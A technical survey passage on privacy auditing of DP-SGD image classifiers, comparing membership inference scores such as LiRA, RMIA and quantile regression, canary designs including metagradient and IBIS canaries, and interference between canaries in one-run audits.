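Real classifiers behave much like the example. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network on 25,000 images, kept another 25,000 as non-members and guessed membership from the loss. The guesses were right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members. For the 1% with the highest loss, the guesses were always right.

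That makes the raw loss nearly useless to an attacker who wants to identify members, but an auditor gets the same credit for a correct guess of "out" as for a correct guess of "in". The top 1% is about 500 images, and 500 right guesses out of 500 would certify ε ≥ 5.1 at δ = 0. But this works only because the network had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so a badly classified image was almost certainly a non-member. Classifiers trained with DP-SGD misclassify members about as often as non-members, so their high-loss images include many of both.

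Carlini and colleagues also trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to see how the loss on an image changes when that image is in the training set. Images differed in how high their loss was when they were left out and, separately, in how far it fell when they were included. Some unusual images were easy to memorise, and some ordinary ones were hard to fit. The example above covers only the differences in loss when images are left out.

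### Subtracting a reference model's loss

The simplest correction comes from Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*. They subtract the average score that reference models give to the same image:

score(x) = −loss(w_T, x) + average over reference models g of loss(g, x).

The formula is the optimal test from 2019 with a plain average in place of τ(z).

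Watson and colleagues tested it on ordinary classifiers, using one reference model trained on separate images with the same settings.

| Dataset | AUC, raw loss | AUC, calibrated | Accuracy, raw loss | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented training | 0.603 | 0.690 | 0.609 | 0.626 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.829 |
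| CIFAR-100, augmented training | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.785 | 0.765 |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 0.542 | 0.545 |

Calibration raised the AUC in five of the six rows and lowered the accuracy in three. AUC can rise while accuracy falls because a member that the reference model also classifies well no longer stands out. The auditor misses many of these easy members in the middle of the ranking but makes fewer errors at the extremes, which helps an audit that abstains on the middle. At low false positive rates on CIFAR-10, the calibrated score clearly beat random guessing, while the raw loss did not. Using ten reference models instead of one raised the AUC by up to 0.05.

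Watson and colleagues also describe a version that takes less compute but requires the final weights. The auditor resumes training the audited model on separate images and uses the result as the reference model. Networks tend to forget their original training images as they learn new ones, and they forget unusual images first, so a member's loss rises. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUC of 0.708, about halfway between the AUCs from the raw loss and from a reference model trained from scratch.

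Subtracting the audited model's loss from the reference loss biases the score against easy images. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, an image's calibrated score cannot exceed its reference loss. An image with a reference loss of 0.1 scores at most 0.1, even if the audited model has memorised it completely. A hard non-member whose loss happens to be 4.0 in the audited model, with a reference loss of 5.5, scores 1.5.

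*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports this overlap in practice. Calibration greatly raised the scores of some non-members with medium or high losses, which the raw loss would have ranked correctly. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) proposes training a classifier on the raw score, the calibrated score, the label and information about similar images. An auditor could use such a classifier if it were trained using reference models whose training sets the auditor knows.

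### Modelling each image's scores: LiRA

Subtraction corrects for an image's average loss but ignores how much that loss varies between training runs. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues uses both:

1. The auditor trains N reference models on random subsets of the data, so that each image is in half of them.
2. For each image, the auditor computes the logit φ = log(p/(1 − p)) in every reference model, where p is the probability given to the label.
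3. The auditor fits one normal distribution to the logits from models trained with the image and another to the logits from models trained without it.
4. The score is the density of the audited model's logit under the "in" distribution divided by its density under the "out" distribution:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out).

LiRA uses the logit because neither the loss nor the probability is close to normally distributed. Probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and losses cluster near 0 with a long tail.

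Accounting for variance can distinguish images that get the same score from subtraction alone. For example, two hypothetical images might each have an average logit of 2 when left out of training and 3 when included, and a logit of 3 in the audited model. Subtracting the left-out average gives both a score of 1. If the first image's logit varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, its likelihood ratio is e^0.5, or about 1.6. If the second image's logit has a standard deviation of 0.25, its ratio is e^8, or about 3,000.

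The full method needs reference models trained on the canaries themselves. An offline version uses only models trained without them and asks how surprising the observed logit would be for a non-member:

Λ = Φ((φ − μ_out)/σ_out).

With the same number of reference models, the offline version found at most 20% fewer members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on networks trained without privacy, using 256 reference models.

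| Attack | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 70.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA was only 4 percentage points more accurate than the raw loss, but it gives a much tighter bound at low false positive rates. Without any allowance for sampling error, LiRA's true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1% gives ε ≥ ln 84 = 4.4. At the same false positive rate, Watson and colleagues' 1.3% gives ε ≥ 2.6, and the raw loss gives no bound above zero. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) likewise concludes that using a separate threshold for each example greatly improves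 membership inference.

Adjusting only for the difficulty of each class would take much less computation, but Carlini and colleagues found that this raised neither the accuracy nor the number of members identified at low false positive rates.

### Comparing the image with others: RMIA

LiRA needs many models to estimate its normal distributions. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA that works with one or two. It tests the canary x against many other images z drawn from the same population, asking whether the audited model is better explained by training on x or on z. By Bayes' rule,

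LR(x, z) = r(x)/r(z), where r(x) = p(x)/p̄(x).

Here p(x) is the probability the audited model gives to the image's label, and p̄(x) is the average of that probability over reference models. The score is the share of images z for which LR(x, z) is at least a constant γ, usually close to 1.

If an ordinary one-run audit uses the same comparison images for every canary, the share never falls as r(x) rises, so RMIA ranks the canaries by r(x), apart from ties. With one reference model and no other adjustment, log r(x) equals the calibrated loss of Watson and colleagues. Any difference between the auditor's guesses under the two scores then comes from how RMIA estimates p̄(x).

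That estimate should average over models, half of them trained on x. The offline version uses only models trained without x, so it scales their average upward, because training on an image usually raises its probability. Scaling every image by the same factor would not change their order, so the adjustment can improve the ranking only if the factor differs between images.

With a single reference model on CIFAR-100, Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that their attack has an AUC at least 25% higher than LiRA's and finds about ten times as many members with no false positives. They describe LiRA as close to random guessing when reference models are scarce.

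### Predicting the score from the image

Quantile regression needs no reference models. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) record the audited model's score on images they know were not used in training, then train a second network to predict a high quantile of the score from the image. For a target false positive rate α, that network learns a threshold q(x) that non-members resembling x exceed with probability α. The attacker guesses "member" when the image's score is at least q(x).

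The network learns the quantile by minimising the pinball loss, which for a prediction q and an actual score s is

max{ α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q) }.

With α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.99 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.01 for a prediction one unit too high. The average penalty is lowest when 99% of the scores fall below the prediction.

A reference model shows how the same image would score in a different training run. Quantile regression keeps the audited model fixed and learns how it scores similar images, so it can correct only for difficulty that is visible in the image. Its predictions are poor for unusual images that resemble nothing in the held-out data. But the attacker doesn't need to know the audited model's architecture or training settings, which LiRA's reference models must match closely.

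On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the target, Bertran and colleagues' single quantile regressor found more members than LiRA at every false positive rate. On CIFAR-10 it beat a single loss threshold but trailed the reference-model attacks. They attribute the shortfall to the smaller amount of data, because the attack with the lowest pinball loss was always the strongest. In figures collected by Jebreel and colleagues, quantile regression found 27.7% of members on ImageNet but 0.18% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would find 0.1%.

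### What the corrections cost, and which data they may use

| Score | Formula | Extra training | Queries to the audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | log p | None | One per canary |
| Calibrated loss | log p minus the reference average of log p | One to ten reference models | One per canary |
| LiRA | Ratio of two normal densities of the logit | 64 to 256 reference models | One per canary, or several with altered copies |
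| RMIA | Share of images z with r(x)/r(z) ≥ γ | One to four reference models | One per canary, plus the comparison images |
| Quantile regression | Score compared with a predicted quantile | One regressor | One per canary, plus the held-out images |

Training 256 reference models would remove the computational advantage of a one-run audit, especially since each should imitate the audited run, including its private training. An auditor who randomly and independently decided whether to include each canary in each model's training set would also have each canary's scores with and without inclusion, which is the data a multi-run audit uses. RMIA with one reference model still roughly doubles the training. It also needs suitable data, and images reserved for the reference model can't be used to train the private model, whose accuracy depends heavily on the size of its training set.

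Quantile regression replaces the second classifier with a regressor that needs no private training. Jebreel and colleagues still put the method in their most resource-intensive category, because the regressor is a deep network that takes substantial tuning.

As with any score, all of these corrections keep an audit valid if they depend on the canaries' coins only through the audited model. Quantile regression needs images that were not in the training set. The left-out canaries qualify, but an auditor who trains the regressor on them has used the coins to choose its training data, which breaks this condition. A flexible regressor could memorise the left-out canaries' scores and predict them more accurately than those of the included canaries. The auditor could then tell the two groups apart even if the audited model had ignored its training data. One valid alternative is to reveal the coins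 for half of the canaries, train the regressor on the left-out canaries in that half, and guess only on the other half.

### Quantile regression in a one-run audit

Terrance Liu and colleagues tested this adjustment on DP-SGD in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, planted ordinary images with their correct labels, and used only the final model. Wrong labels had not improved the bounds in early tests.

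They made two changes to the attack by Bertran and colleagues. Since CIFAR-10 is small, their regressor predicts a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each image's score, a variant that Bertran and colleagues had also proposed. It learns them by minimising the average of

(s − μ(x))²/(2σ(x)²) + log σ(x)

over held-out images. And since a one-run audit needs a ranking, they use the predicted probability that a non-member would score lower than the canary did:

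score(x) = Φ((s(x) − μ(x))/σ(x)).

This is the formula of offline LiRA, with the mean and standard deviation predicted by a regressor instead of measured in reference models.

The audits used between 5,000 and 47,500 training images. The regressor was trained on the remaining 10,000 images in the largest audit and on 20,000 in the others. Half of the canaries went into training each time. The table gives lower bounds on ε averaged over five runs, first with the analysis by Steinke and colleagues, then with the one by Mahloujifar and colleagues, and finally with whichever gave the higher bound in each run. Each cell shows the bound from the raw loss, then the bound from the adjusted score.

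| Training images | Canaries | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47,500 | 5,000 | 0.159 → 0.210 | 0.147 → 0.134 | 0.208 → 0.253 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.055 → 0.146 | 0.086 → 0.246 | 0.098 → 0.268 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.128 → 0.165 | 0.191 → 0.313 | 0.204 → 0.324 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.202 → 0.201 | 0.172 → 0.339 | 0.216 → 0.364 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.227 → 0.341 | 0.115 → 0.217 | 0.241 → 0.356 |
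| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.181 → 0.280 | 0.175 → 0.240 | 0.237 → 0.364 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.299 → 0.279 | 0.234 → 0.486 | 0.393 → 0.503 |

The adjusted score gave a higher average than the raw loss in all seven rows of the last column and in 11 of the 14 comparisons that used a single analysis. The raw loss gave the higher average in the other three, by at most 0.020. The paper's text gives that largest gap as 0.20, but its table shows 0.299 against 0.279. Some relative gains were large, including an almost threefold gain with 20,000 training images. In absolute terms, the averages in the last column rose by between 0.045 and 0.170.

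The paper gives no theoretical ε for these models, so the bounds cannot be expressed as a share of it. The set-up follows Steinke and colleagues, who trained models at ε values from 1 to 8. Even if ε was 1 here, the best average bound would be about half of it, and most would be about a third or less.

The absolute values are also unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues chose the number of guesses. They tried every multiple of ten, from 10 up to the largest number possible, and kept the highest bound. With 5,000 canaries, that is up to 500 attempts per audit, and they also chose the better of two analyses. Small guess counts are particularly risky. Random guessing gets at least nine out of ten right about 1% of the time, and nine out of ten gives a bound of 0.43, higher than most of the averages in the table. Both scores went through the same search, so the comparison between them is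 more trustworthy than either number alone. Still, the tables don't show the spread across the five runs, and some of the smaller differences could be chance.

The comparison also changes both the score and the correction for difficulty. The baseline ranks canaries by loss, while the regressor uses a margin between the network's raw outputs, or logits. The full paper defines this margin as the true class's logit minus the sum of the others, and a workshop version defines it as the true class's logit minus the next highest. If "sum" means the logarithm of the summed exponentials, the margin equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the true class, and it ranks images exactly as the loss does. The margin over the next-highest class can rank them differently, so part of the gain could come from the margin and not from the correction for difficulty.

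### Audits with one reference model

In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) compare calibrated scores after converting them into empirical ε. They audit label differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that protects each example's label but treats the image as public.

Their main method leaves the training set unchanged. After training, the auditor flips a coin for each training image and shows the attacker either its real label or a substitute drawn from the predictions of a reference model. The attacker guesses which one it is. On CIFAR-10, they trained the reference model on one half of the 50,000 training images and the target on the other half, then used 10,000 canaries. The score for a label y is

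(M(x)[y] − M′(x)[y]) · (1 − M′(x)[y])²,

where M is the audited model, M′ is the reference model and the brackets pick out the probability of label y. The difference corrects for how plausible the label already was. The other factor favours images whose substitute label probably differs from the real one, since the attacker has nothing to detect when the two are the same.

Watson and colleagues' calibrated loss, with the same reference model, gave similar bounds on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of advertising clicks. RMIA with that single reference model did slightly better than either, mostly at high theoretical ε. The gap was much larger for a model trained without privacy to classify the sentiment of tweets.

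| Attack | Empirical ε, tweets |
|---|---|
| Calibrated loss | 0.72 ± 0.15 |
| Guessing the real label | 2.34 ± 0.25 |
| RMIA | 2.52 ± 0.32 |

The calibrated loss and RMIA used the same kind of reference model, so the difference between 0.72 and 2.52 must come mainly from how they used it. A calibrated score can evidently leave most of the information in a reference model unused. However, this is only one experiment, and it used tweets rather than images.

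Kalemaj and colleagues did not include the raw loss in these comparisons, so the results don't show how much calibration adds. The privacy guarantee for their models also covers only labels, whereas DP-SGD's covers whole examples. A membership attack on their models can therefore exploit traces of the image itself.

The label-guessing method also assumes that an attacker can't tell the reference model's labels from real ones without seeing the audited model. Otherwise, the audit would overstate the leak. The theorem allows for this with a term for the distance between the two label distributions, but the experiments set it to zero. In a synthetic test, a distance of 0.01 pushed the certified ε close to zero.

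When Kalemaj and colleagues fixed the number of guesses at 1% of the canaries, instead of trying every percentage and keeping the best, their CIFAR-10 bounds fell by between 1% and 10%. This choice mattered more in the audits that Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated.

### How much there is to recover under private training

Most evidence for calibration comes from classifiers that closely fit their training images. Watson and colleagues also tried it on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD. At a theoretical ε of 100 or 1,000, the calibrated loss could still identify a small group of members with high precision. As ε approached 1, both the calibrated and raw scores did no better than random guessing. The most vulnerable images, which were identified at ε = 1,000 but not at ε ≤ 10, were often unusual for their class.

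*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. An auditor could compute this ratio before training any reference models. Strong DP-SGD usually brings it close to 1, which suggests that LiRA would perform poorly on ordinary images. Jebreel and colleagues also report that LiRA's success falls sharply under more realistic conditions, including training designed to limit overfitting and a population in which members are rare. Reduced overfitting also affects a privacy audit, but the rarity of members doesn't, because an audit decides whether each canary is a member by a fair coin flip.

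Multi-run audits give a rough idea of how much a perfect correction could help, since differences in difficulty between images don't affect them. With ordinary starting weights and a theoretical ε of 10, the multi-run audit by Modi and colleagues gave a lower bound of 0.47 for a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image. A one-run audit could exceed this, because it pools many canaries and some may leak more than that image. But the result suggests that correcting for difficulty would leave most of the gap between the measured bound and the theoretical ε for such canaries.

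## Can canaries be designed so that the loss separates them?

Adjusting the score for difficulty can only recover information that a canary has already left in the model. The auditor also chooses which canaries to plant, which Boglioni and colleagues call the auditor's main remaining freedom once the audit procedure is fixed. Steinke and colleagues suggest building canaries that are easy to identify and training on real images alongside them, so that the model stays useful.

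The loss score works best on a canary whose loss is low if the trainer included it and high if not. An ordinary picture of a ship usually has a low loss even when it is left out, because the network learns to classify ships from the other training images. A random pattern with a random label has a high loss when it is left out, but its loss may also stay high when it is included if the noise in DP-SGD stops the network from learning it. The gap between the two losses must also be large compared with the variation from other sources, such as the random starting weights and the other canaries.

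DP-SGD limits how large this gap can get because clipping caps a canary's contribution to each step, and a canary with a short gradient contributes less than the cap. The gradient's length depends partly on the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's raw output for class i. This derivative is p_i − y_i, where p_i is the predicted probability of class i and y_i is 1 for the canary's label and 0 otherwise. For the label's output, it is −0.05 if the network gives the label a probability of 0.95 and −0.99, about twenty times as large, if the probability is 0.01. A canary that the network classifies badly therefore tends to have a longer gradient, which brings its contribution closer to the cap.

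### Ordinary, mislabelled, blank and ClipBKD images

The simplest canary is an ordinary image with its correct label. It doesn't reduce accuracy, and it measures leakage on the kind of data the model was built for, but training on it can lower the loss only slightly. Suppose a classifier that wasn't trained on a particular frog picture gives "frog" a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. The loss on that picture is about 0.09, and training on it can't lower the loss below zero.

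If the auditor labels the same picture "truck", a model that was not trained on it has a loss of 4.6. A model that has learned the wrong label just well enough to give it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. A wrong label should therefore help by raising the loss of left-out canaries and keeping the gradients of included ones large. But the training set also contains thousands of correctly labelled frogs, whose gradients push the network towards "frog".

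A blank image avoids this conflict because it resembles nothing else in the data. It works for a multi-run audit, which needs only one canary, but a one-run audit needs hundreds, and copies of a blank image would be almost impossible to tell apart.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea introduced ClipBKD canaries in 2020. These canaries lie in the direction in which the training images vary least, so the other images have little effect on them. In a linear classifier, an image's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by the image. The canary's gradient therefore also lies in this direction, and clipping shortens it without turning it.

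Yoon, Jeung and No (2024), in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, compared all four kinds in multi-run audits on MNIST at a theoretical ε of 10. Scoring each canary by its own loss gave these bounds:

| Canary | Empirical ε |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.00 |
| Mislabelled image | 0.93 |
| Blank image | 1.29 |
| ClipBKD image | 1.56 |

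The multi-run audits by Modi and colleagues also ranked ClipBKD above mislabelled images, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

ClipBKD canaries performed worse than ordinary images when Boglioni and colleagues adapted the method to one-run audits by building 1,000 canaries from 1,000 directions. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the paired audit, in which the auditor picks the member from each pair of canaries, gave a bound of 0.270 for these canaries and 0.405 for ordinary images. They note that the method was never meant to produce many canaries. They also describe using the "top" components of the data, which normally means the directions of greatest variance. If so, their canaries lay where real images vary most, the opposite of the original design, and the result is weak evidence about ClipBKD itself.

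### Does a wrong label help in practice?

Researchers disagree about whether mislabelling canaries helps. Terrance Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from wrong labels in their early tests for *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, but they published no numbers for the comparison.

Boglioni and colleagues audited models on four image datasets, with and without pretraining, at five values of ε and with two methods of analysis. Mislabelled images gave a higher average bound than ordinary ones in only 47 of the 80 comparisons. Which kind did better also depended on the setting. Under the analysis by Steinke and colleagues, mislabelled images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, did better in every comparison without pretraining and worse in every comparison with it.

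A third study, *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026), found a large benefit from mislabelling canaries. It planted 1,000 canaries in Wide ResNets trained without differential privacy and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%, where random guessing would also find 5% of members. The true positive rate for mislabelled canaries was 22% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5% and 6% for ordinary images. Those networks used data augmentation and averaged their weights over training, both of which reduce memorisation. Without these measures, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% for mislabelled canaries and still only 6% for ordinary ones.

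The results are easier to reconcile when models trained with and without DP-SGD are considered separately. A network trained without noise can memorise wrong labels, and the loss then reveals them. DP-SGD limits this memorisation. When Dagréou and colleagues audited models trained with DP-SGD, mislabelled canaries gave a bound of 0.45 at ε = 10, compared with 0.21 for ordinary images, but the 0.45 had a standard deviation of 0.43. At ε = 4 the order reversed, with 0.16 for mislabelled images and 0.25 for ordinary ones. Any benefit from wrong labels under strong privacy is too small for these experiments to detect.

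### Optimising the pixels through training

Boglioni and colleagues replaced these rules of thumb with an optimisation. An auditor would ideally adjust the canaries to maximise the empirical ε, but sorting scores and counting correct guesses gives no useful gradient. They therefore minimise the loss gap between the two halves of the canary set:

φ(w) = Σ_in loss(w, z) − Σ_out loss(w, z),

where w is the final model, the first sum covers the included canaries and the second covers those left out. The value is lowest when included canaries have small losses and excluded ones have large losses.

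Lowering φ requires knowing how each pixel affects the result of training. Changing a pixel of an included canary changes that canary's gradient in every step that uses it, and hence all later weights. A metagradient is the derivative of the final result through all of these steps. Computing one was impractical for all but very small training runs until Engstrom and co-workers published a more efficient method in 2025.

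1. Start with 1,000 images from the dataset.
2. Split them at random into two halves and train a small network, a ResNet-9, on the ordinary images plus one half. This training has no privacy protection.
3. Compute the loss gap φ and its metagradient with respect to every canary pixel.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers φ.
5. Repeat 500 times, each time with a new split, new starting weights and a new order of the data.

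The changing splits and starting weights favour canaries that work in any run over ones tuned to one run. The finished images look like random shapes and patterns. Producing a set takes 96 to 120 hours on one A100 GPU, but the auditor can reuse the canaries for different networks and privacy levels.

One weakness of φ is that it adds up losses, whereas an audit depends on their ranking. Raising an excluded canary's loss from 10 to 15 lowers φ by 5 but may not change any guesses.

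To test the canaries, Boglioni and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 16-4 on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, using 49,000 ordinary images and 500 of the 1,000 canaries. They started some models from random weights and pretrained others without privacy on public ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They scored each canary by the final model's loss on it and averaged the bounds over five runs. The table shows the results of the paired audit at three of the five privacy levels.

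| Canaries | Random start, ε = 8 | Random start, ε = 4 | Random start, ε = 1 | Pretrained, ε = 8 | Pretrained, ε = 4 | Pretrained, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.405 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.687 | 0.456 | 0.077 |
| Mislabelled | 0.225 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.378 | 0.016 |
| ClipBKD | 0.270 | 0.193 | 0.165 | 0.841 | 0.184 | 0.030 |
| Metagradient | 0.732 | 0.229 | 0.000 | 1.207 | 0.594 | 0.118 |
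| Gradient Max | 0.970 | 0.272 | 0.263 | 1.793 | 0.403 | 0.368 |

At ε = 8, the metagradient canaries raised the bound by about 80% over ordinary images, whether or not the model was pretrained. The bounds are still only 9% and 15% of the theoretical ε. With the older analysis by Steinke and colleagues, the bound rose less, from 0.285 to 0.392 without pretraining and from 0.477 to 0.665 with it.

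The canaries also worked on a small vision transformer. The paired audit at ε = 8 gave 0.712 for metagradient canaries and 0.093 for ordinary images. After pretraining, it gave 1.742 and 0.288. This transfer is useful because an auditor may not know which network the trainer will use.

At ε = 1 the gains were inconsistent, which Boglioni and colleagues attribute mainly to the noise that DP-SGD adds. Like Liu and colleagues, they also tried many numbers of guesses and kept the highest bound, so differences of about 0.1 in these audits carry little information. On MNIST without pretraining, the older analysis gave ordinary images a bound of 0.212 at ε = 8 and 0.217 at ε = 1. Real leakage should shrink as training becomes more private, so most of each bound probably comes from keeping the highest of many.

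### Long gradients as a cheaper target

A reviewer of the paper suggested the idea behind Gradient Max, the last row of the table. The method starts with 1,000 test images and a ResNet-9 already trained without privacy, then changes the pixels to make the gradient of the loss as long as possible. This targets the clipping limit directly and avoids differentiating through training.

On CIFAR-10 the simpler method usually beat the metagradient canaries, and it gave the highest bound in the table, 1.793 at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100 the two were about equal. The simpler method did worse on MNIST and much worse on Fashion-MNIST, where its bound for pretrained models at ε = 8 was 0.227, compared with 1.483 for the metagradient canaries. It also did not transfer reliably to the vision transformer, where its bound on CIFAR-10 with pretraining was 0.205, lower than the bound from ordinary images.

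A likely reason is that Gradient Max measures the gradient in one trained network, and the same image may produce a quite different gradient in another network or early in training. The length of a gradient also doesn't indicate its direction. If several canaries move the weights in the same direction, the loss on one of them reveals little about whether that canary was in the training set.

### Interference between canaries

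In a one-run audit, all the included canaries affect the same weights, so including one can change the loss of another. Suppose the auditor labels five similar frog pictures "truck", and including one of them lowers its own loss by 1.0 and the loss of each of the others by 0.5. Each of the other four is included with probability one half, so together they add noise to the first canary's loss with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the 1.0 difference the auditor is trying to detect. A multi-run audit avoids this because it varies one canary at a time.

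Keinan and colleagues use a simple algorithm to show how severe interference can be. It reports only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knows whether each of the other canaries was included can work out the last one with certainty, so the algorithm has no privacy at all. A one-run auditor doesn't know whether any of the canaries were included, so an output of "odd" leaves each canary as likely to be in as out, and no score can do better than chance.

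Differential privacy covers an attacker who knows every other example, which is much more than the one-run auditor knows. To measure the difference, Keinan and colleagues define a distributional privacy loss for canary i and an output o:

ℓ_i(o) = ln( P[o | canary i in] / P[o | canary i out] ).

The probabilities average over the other canaries' coins and the randomness in training. Averaging can only make the two cases harder to distinguish, so |ℓ_i| never exceeds ε when δ = 0.

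The values ℓ_i determine exactly how accurate a one-run audit can be. An auditor who must make k guesses does best by guessing on the k canaries with the largest |ℓ_i|, and the expected accuracy is then the average of e^|ℓ_i|/(1 + e^|ℓ_i|) over those canaries. If |ℓ_i| is 0.5 for every canary, expected accuracy is at most 62%, and the audit would give an ε of about 0.5 even if the true value were 8.

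A one-run audit can approach the true ε only if the number of canaries with |ℓ_i| close to ε keeps growing as the auditor adds canaries. Algorithms that process each example separately meet this condition, but a neural network may not, because it combines all its training examples in one set of weights.

Besides interference, an audit can be limited by how rarely the algorithm leaks data. Keinan and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will almost always reveal nothing, so the auditor's best expected accuracy is 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5% for p = 0.01, however well the canaries are designed.

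### How many canaries are too many?

In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion with information theory. They treat each coin as one bit that the auditor sends through a noisy channel, the training run, and then tries to recover. Differential privacy sets a minimum error rate for each bit. They prove that the auditor cannot reach this minimum if a recovered bit also depends on the other canaries' bits.

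They add that dependence between errors makes the average error rate less certain. With 1,000 independent bits and an error rate of 20%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If all errors came in groups of ten, the standard deviation would rise to 4 points. Their rule is that an audit with n canaries needs at least n independent sources of privacy noise. For a sum of vectors with Gaussian noise in d coordinates, one run suffices when n is large, d is at least n, and each canary has its own coordinate. When d is much smaller than n, they recommend many runs.

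Experiments by Keinan and colleagues complicate this advice. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates at ε = 2, planted gradients directly and let the auditor see every step. With one canary per coordinate, an auditor making 100 guesses obtained an average bound on ε of 0.49. The bound rose to 0.62 with eight canaries per coordinate, then fell again with many more.

Abstention seems to explain the difference. In Xiang and colleagues' analysis, the auditor guesses every bit, so extra interference makes every guess more likely to be wrong. An auditor who makes only 100 guesses can choose them from the extremes of 8,000 scores instead of 1,000, and up to a point this outweighs the interference. The best number of image canaries is harder to predict because they do not have separate coordinates.

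Keinan and colleagues also propose an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the result of each coin flip after guessing it and uses that result for later guesses. In the odd-or-even example with ten canaries, an auditor who had learned nine of the flips would know the tenth. They prove that the method is valid, and in a simulated single step of DP-SGD its bounds kept rising as they added canaries. None of these papers tried it with an image classifier's loss. To do so, an auditor would need to estimate how much each known canary had changed the losses of the others.

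### Choosing canaries that leave each other alone

Dagréou and colleagues designed IBIS to find canaries that are both easy to detect and unlikely to interfere. It begins with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For the loss score, the influence of image z′ on image z is

I(z, z′) = ∇loss(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. I(z, z) is the self-influence, an estimate of how much including z lowers its own loss. A large I(z, z′) between different images means that one coin affects both losses.

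IBIS keeps the 10,000 training images with the highest self-influence and picks 1,000 of them one at a time. Each pick is the image with the highest ratio of self-influence to its largest influence from any canary already chosen. For example, IBIS picks an image with a self-influence of 5 and a largest influence of 1 from a chosen canary (a ratio of 5) before one with values of 9 and 6 (a ratio of 1.5), even though the first has lower self-influence.

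The second stage changes the pixels while keeping the labels fixed. It compares a reference model trained without any canaries with a model trained on all of them, and adjusts the images so that their losses are high in the first and low in the second. Comparing just these two models makes sense only if the canaries hardly affect one another, so IBIS adds a penalty:

λ · Σ ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩², summed over pairs of different canaries.

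Here φ(x) is the network's internal representation of an image, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when all the representations are at right angles to each other.

The idea comes from linear regression, for which Dagréou and colleagues derive an exact formula. Including canary 1 changes the loss on canary 2 by a multiple of x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂, where K is computed from the training images, so canary 1 has no effect on that loss if the product is zero. The penalty applies to the last layer of a deep network because that layer is a linear model of the representations. However, the penalty leaves out K⁻¹ and treats the earlier layers as fixed, so it only approximates the condition that the product is zero.

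On CIFAR-10 without differential privacy, the penalty cut a direct measure of interference by about a factor of ten and raised the true positive rate at 5% false positives from 11% to 31%. The table below compares the finished canaries with the simpler kinds, giving the average over 15 runs and the lowest run in brackets.

| Canaries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBIS | 31% (17%) | 35% (27%) |
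| Mislabelled | 22% (12%) | 33% (24%) |
| Ordinary | 5% (2%) | 6% (4%) |

The advantage over mislabelled images is modest on CIFAR-10 and within the spread of the runs on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it also depends on knowing the training recipe. When IBIS left out the data augmentation that the audited model would use, its rate was 21%, about the same as for mislabelled images.

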